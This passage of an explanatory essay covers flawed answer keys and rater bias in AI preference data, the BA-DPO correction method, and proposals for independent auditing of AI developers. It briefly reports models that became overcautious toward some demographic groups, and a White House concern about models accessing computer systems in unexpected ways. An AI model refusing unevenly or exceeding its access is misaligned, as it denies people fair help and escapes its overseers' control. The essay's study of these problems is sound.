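Language researchers have long believed that each item has a single correct or "gold" label, as Xu and colleagues note. This works well for questions about drug doses, but badly when the people who write the answer key treat their own side of a legitimate disagreement as correct.

Suppose the founding urologists write a 100-item test and two doctors apply. Eighty items have settled answers. The other twenty are like the PSA question, on which 60 per cent of doctors would side with the founders and 40 per cent would not.

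| | Careless doctor who shares the founders' view | Careful doctor who holds the minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Settled items answered correctly | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Contested items that match the key | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Score | 92 | 85 |
| Factual errors | 8 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 90, the developer hires the doctor who made eight factual errors and rejects the one who made none, because it recorded the second doctor's fifteen valid minority opinions as errors.

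The reference answers then appear correct, because everyone who passes agrees with most of them. An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat would strengthen the incentive to copy them.

The developer could fix this by having outside doctors answer the items without seeing the key, then scoring applicants only on items where nearly all the outsiders agree. This would take more than a handful of outsiders. If doctors split 60 to 40 in favour of the key on a question, five outsiders would all side with the key about 8 per cent of the time, so one or two of the twenty contested items would probably still look settled. With twenty outsiders, the chance that at most one would disagree with the key is about 1 in 1,900.

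The developer could still use the contested items to spot raters who guess, by repeating them as in the test for drift suggested earlier.

### Checking a whole dataset

Raters can pass all four checks and still produce a poor dataset, because the checks test the raters' choices but not the options they were given. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless dataset, which contains the preference labels that Bai and colleagues collected. By then, developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

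In the harmless part of the dataset, a "harmless" choice is the reply that a worker attacking the model judged the less harmful of two. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these choices, a random tenth. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse.

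The audit did not dispute the workers' choices, which may all have been correct. The labels can still be useful, since a reward model needs to learn which of two replies is worse. But a developer may mistake the preferred replies for good examples. Some training methods, including the one Chehbouni and colleagues used in their experiments, begin by having a model imitate the preferred replies.

Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get a variety of attacks. As a result, one worker asked what the model would write in alphabet soup while others asked about violent crimes, and the dataset gives both equal weight. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset than in the helpful part. When the researchers trained older models on the dataset, the models could become more overcautious about some demographic groups than about others.

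With 4,200 replies, the margin of sampling error is only 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers' judgment is a bigger source of uncertainty, because they sorted the replies themselves. The paper has only five authors, so the auditors were also a small pool. They counted a request for more information as a failure to answer, for example, but another reader might sometimes find such a request sensible.

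### Estimating each rater's bias

A developer that knows what bias to look for can try to correct for it during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF, adjusts a chatbot using preference labels without a separate reward model. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) extend DPO to estimate how strongly each rater favours a feature the developer names in advance, such as length.

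In their model, the chance that rater *k* prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B) + *b*ₖ(*d*(A) − *d*(B)))),

where *r* is an answer's quality, *d* is 1 if the answer has the named feature and 0 if it doesn't, and *b*ₖ is the rater's bias. If two answers are equally good and only A is long, a rater with a bias of 1 towards length picks A 73 per cent of the time.

The method estimates the biases while it trains the chatbot. When a rater who favours long answers picks a long one over a short one, the chatbot learns less from that choice than it normally would. It learns more when the same rater picks the short one. If both answers are long or both are short, the bias has no effect.

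Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on 60 simulated raters with known biases. Each answer ended with a signature, and most of the raters favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's rate of signing with women's names from 50 to 96 per cent, while the corrected method raised it only to about 55 per cent. Across both kinds of name and two models, the correction removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. Its estimates of individual raters' biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers generated the simulated votes with the same formula that the method assumes.

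They then used MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from 227 real raters, which Jha used to compare experts and crowdworkers. Ordinary DPO made the two models' answers 96 and 68 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of a word). The correction removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because some of the longer answers were better.

Collecting more labels can't resolve this uncertainty. Three raters might judge pairs of answers that differ only in whether they urge a PSA test, and lean towards the answer that urges it by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 on the formula's scale. If urging the test adds nothing to an answer's quality, those figures are the raters' biases. If it improves an answer by 1.0, the biases are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same votes.

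Ferrara and colleagues prove that if raters judge enough of the same pairs, their votes reveal how biased they are relative to one another, but not how biased they are as a group. So somebody has to decide how often the finished chatbot should show the feature. The default is to keep the rate it had before this training, along with any existing bias, and the alternative is to set a target. The researchers call this a normative choice and say that the people it affects should be involved.

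They also suggest estimating the group's bias from a few raters known to be unbiased. This seems feasible for a signature, since most people would agree that a name shouldn't affect an answer's score. But choosing the unbiased doctors for the PSA question would amount to writing the answer key again.

The method also corrects only for features that the developer names and software can detect. When Ferrara and colleagues named just one of the two planted biases, the other remained in the chatbot. The median rule described earlier doesn't require anyone to name a bias, but it can't remove a bias that the raters share.

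### Keeping each rater's labels

A simpler version of the method, which estimates a single bias for the whole pool, corrected the chatbots about as well as the version that estimates each rater's bias. A developer could therefore reduce a shared bias without knowing who gave which label. But the simpler version hid a disagreement among the simulated raters. One third of them leaned away from names associated with Black people, and the simpler version predicted their votes no better than chance.

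If each label identifies its rater, even by a code, a developer or an outsider can find such groups, measure the effective number of raters and look for drift. They can also correct for an unbalanced pool, which they could not do from merged labels, using a technique from survey research that Xu and colleagues recommend. Suppose urologists supply 80 per cent of the labels on PSA tests and general practitioners supply 20 per cent. The urologists favour urging the test in 70 per cent of their labels and the general practitioners in 40 per cent, so 64 per cent of all labels favour it. If the developer wants general practitioners to count for 90 per cent, the share in favour falls to 43 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

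Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding decision but also publishes dissenting opinions. A chatbot may also have to give one answer, but its developer can keep a record of the raters who disagreed and revisit it if medical opinion changes.

Such audits can put raters' privacy at risk. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating rater codes and bias estimates as personal data. A code gives little protection in a small specialty, where colleagues could recognise someone from their country, field and working dates. An inaccurate bias estimate could also damage a rater's reputation. If 200 unbiased raters each judged 50 pairs of equally good answers, about 13 of them would pick the same kind of answer at least 32 times by chance and appear biased.

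Ferrara and colleagues suggest that their estimates could flag biased raters while labelling is under way. This would help find raters who mark down answers because of the name at the bottom. But a manager could use the same estimates to remove everyone who disagrees with the majority about PSA tests, so a flag should lead to a conversation, not automatic dismissal.

### Who audits the developers

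A developer can run all these checks on its raters and keep the results private. Outsiders then have to trust the developer unless an independent auditor can see the records.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model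 safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai (2026) observed in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only a few of them and then issue a favourable report.

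Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had already proposed stricter arrangements in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wanted auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also wanted standard contract terms, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board the United States created to oversee corporate auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they also have a stake in the outcome.

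| | Old Gujarat system | Reformed Gujarat system | Six companies' commitments | Brundage and colleagues' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company | Probably the company, with limits on shopping around |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Presumably the company | Alternatives to payment by the company "urgently explored" |
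| Who back-checks the work? | In practice, hardly anyone | Independent engineering colleges | Nobody specified | An oversight body, which could have a second auditor repeat the audit |
| What does an auditor gain from accuracy? | Little | Higher pay in the second year | Nothing specified | Continued accreditation |

The companies' commitments look much more like the old Gujarat system than the reformed one in how auditors are chosen, paid and back-checked. Their auditors may still report honestly, because the six companies are under far more public scrutiny than a textile plant in Surat, and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. But Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certification, and that threat did not keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them.

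The Gujarat reform would be difficult to copy for AI because few organisations can assess the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Some of those organisations will have worked for the developer or for a competitor, and a developer may reasonably object to showing its secrets to a firm picked by lottery. The auditors could also become a small, entrenched pool. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to increase the supply of auditors, and giving people from outside both the AI and auditing industries a significant share of seats on the oversight body's board.

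A workable compromise might start with a list of qualified firms. Each developer could reject firms with a documented conflict of interest, and an independent body would choose at random from the rest. The developers would pay in advance into a common fund, which would pay the auditors a fixed fee. A second firm would then repeat a fifth of the tests without seeing the first firm's results. In Gujarat the auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would choose to check. It would help here too if the first firm didn't know which tests would be repeated.

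The audits also need to cover the raters. None of the commitments with a deadline mentions raters, labels or rubrics, and the White House statement that Reuters quoted emphasised stopping models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could fulfil that brief without looking at any preference labels. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to confidential information, including how a developer trains its models. With that access, an auditor could examine each rater's labels, send a random sample to a second pool of raters and find out who wrote the answer key. The public report would need only summary figures, such as the effective number of raters for each medical specialty and how often the second pool disagreed with the first.
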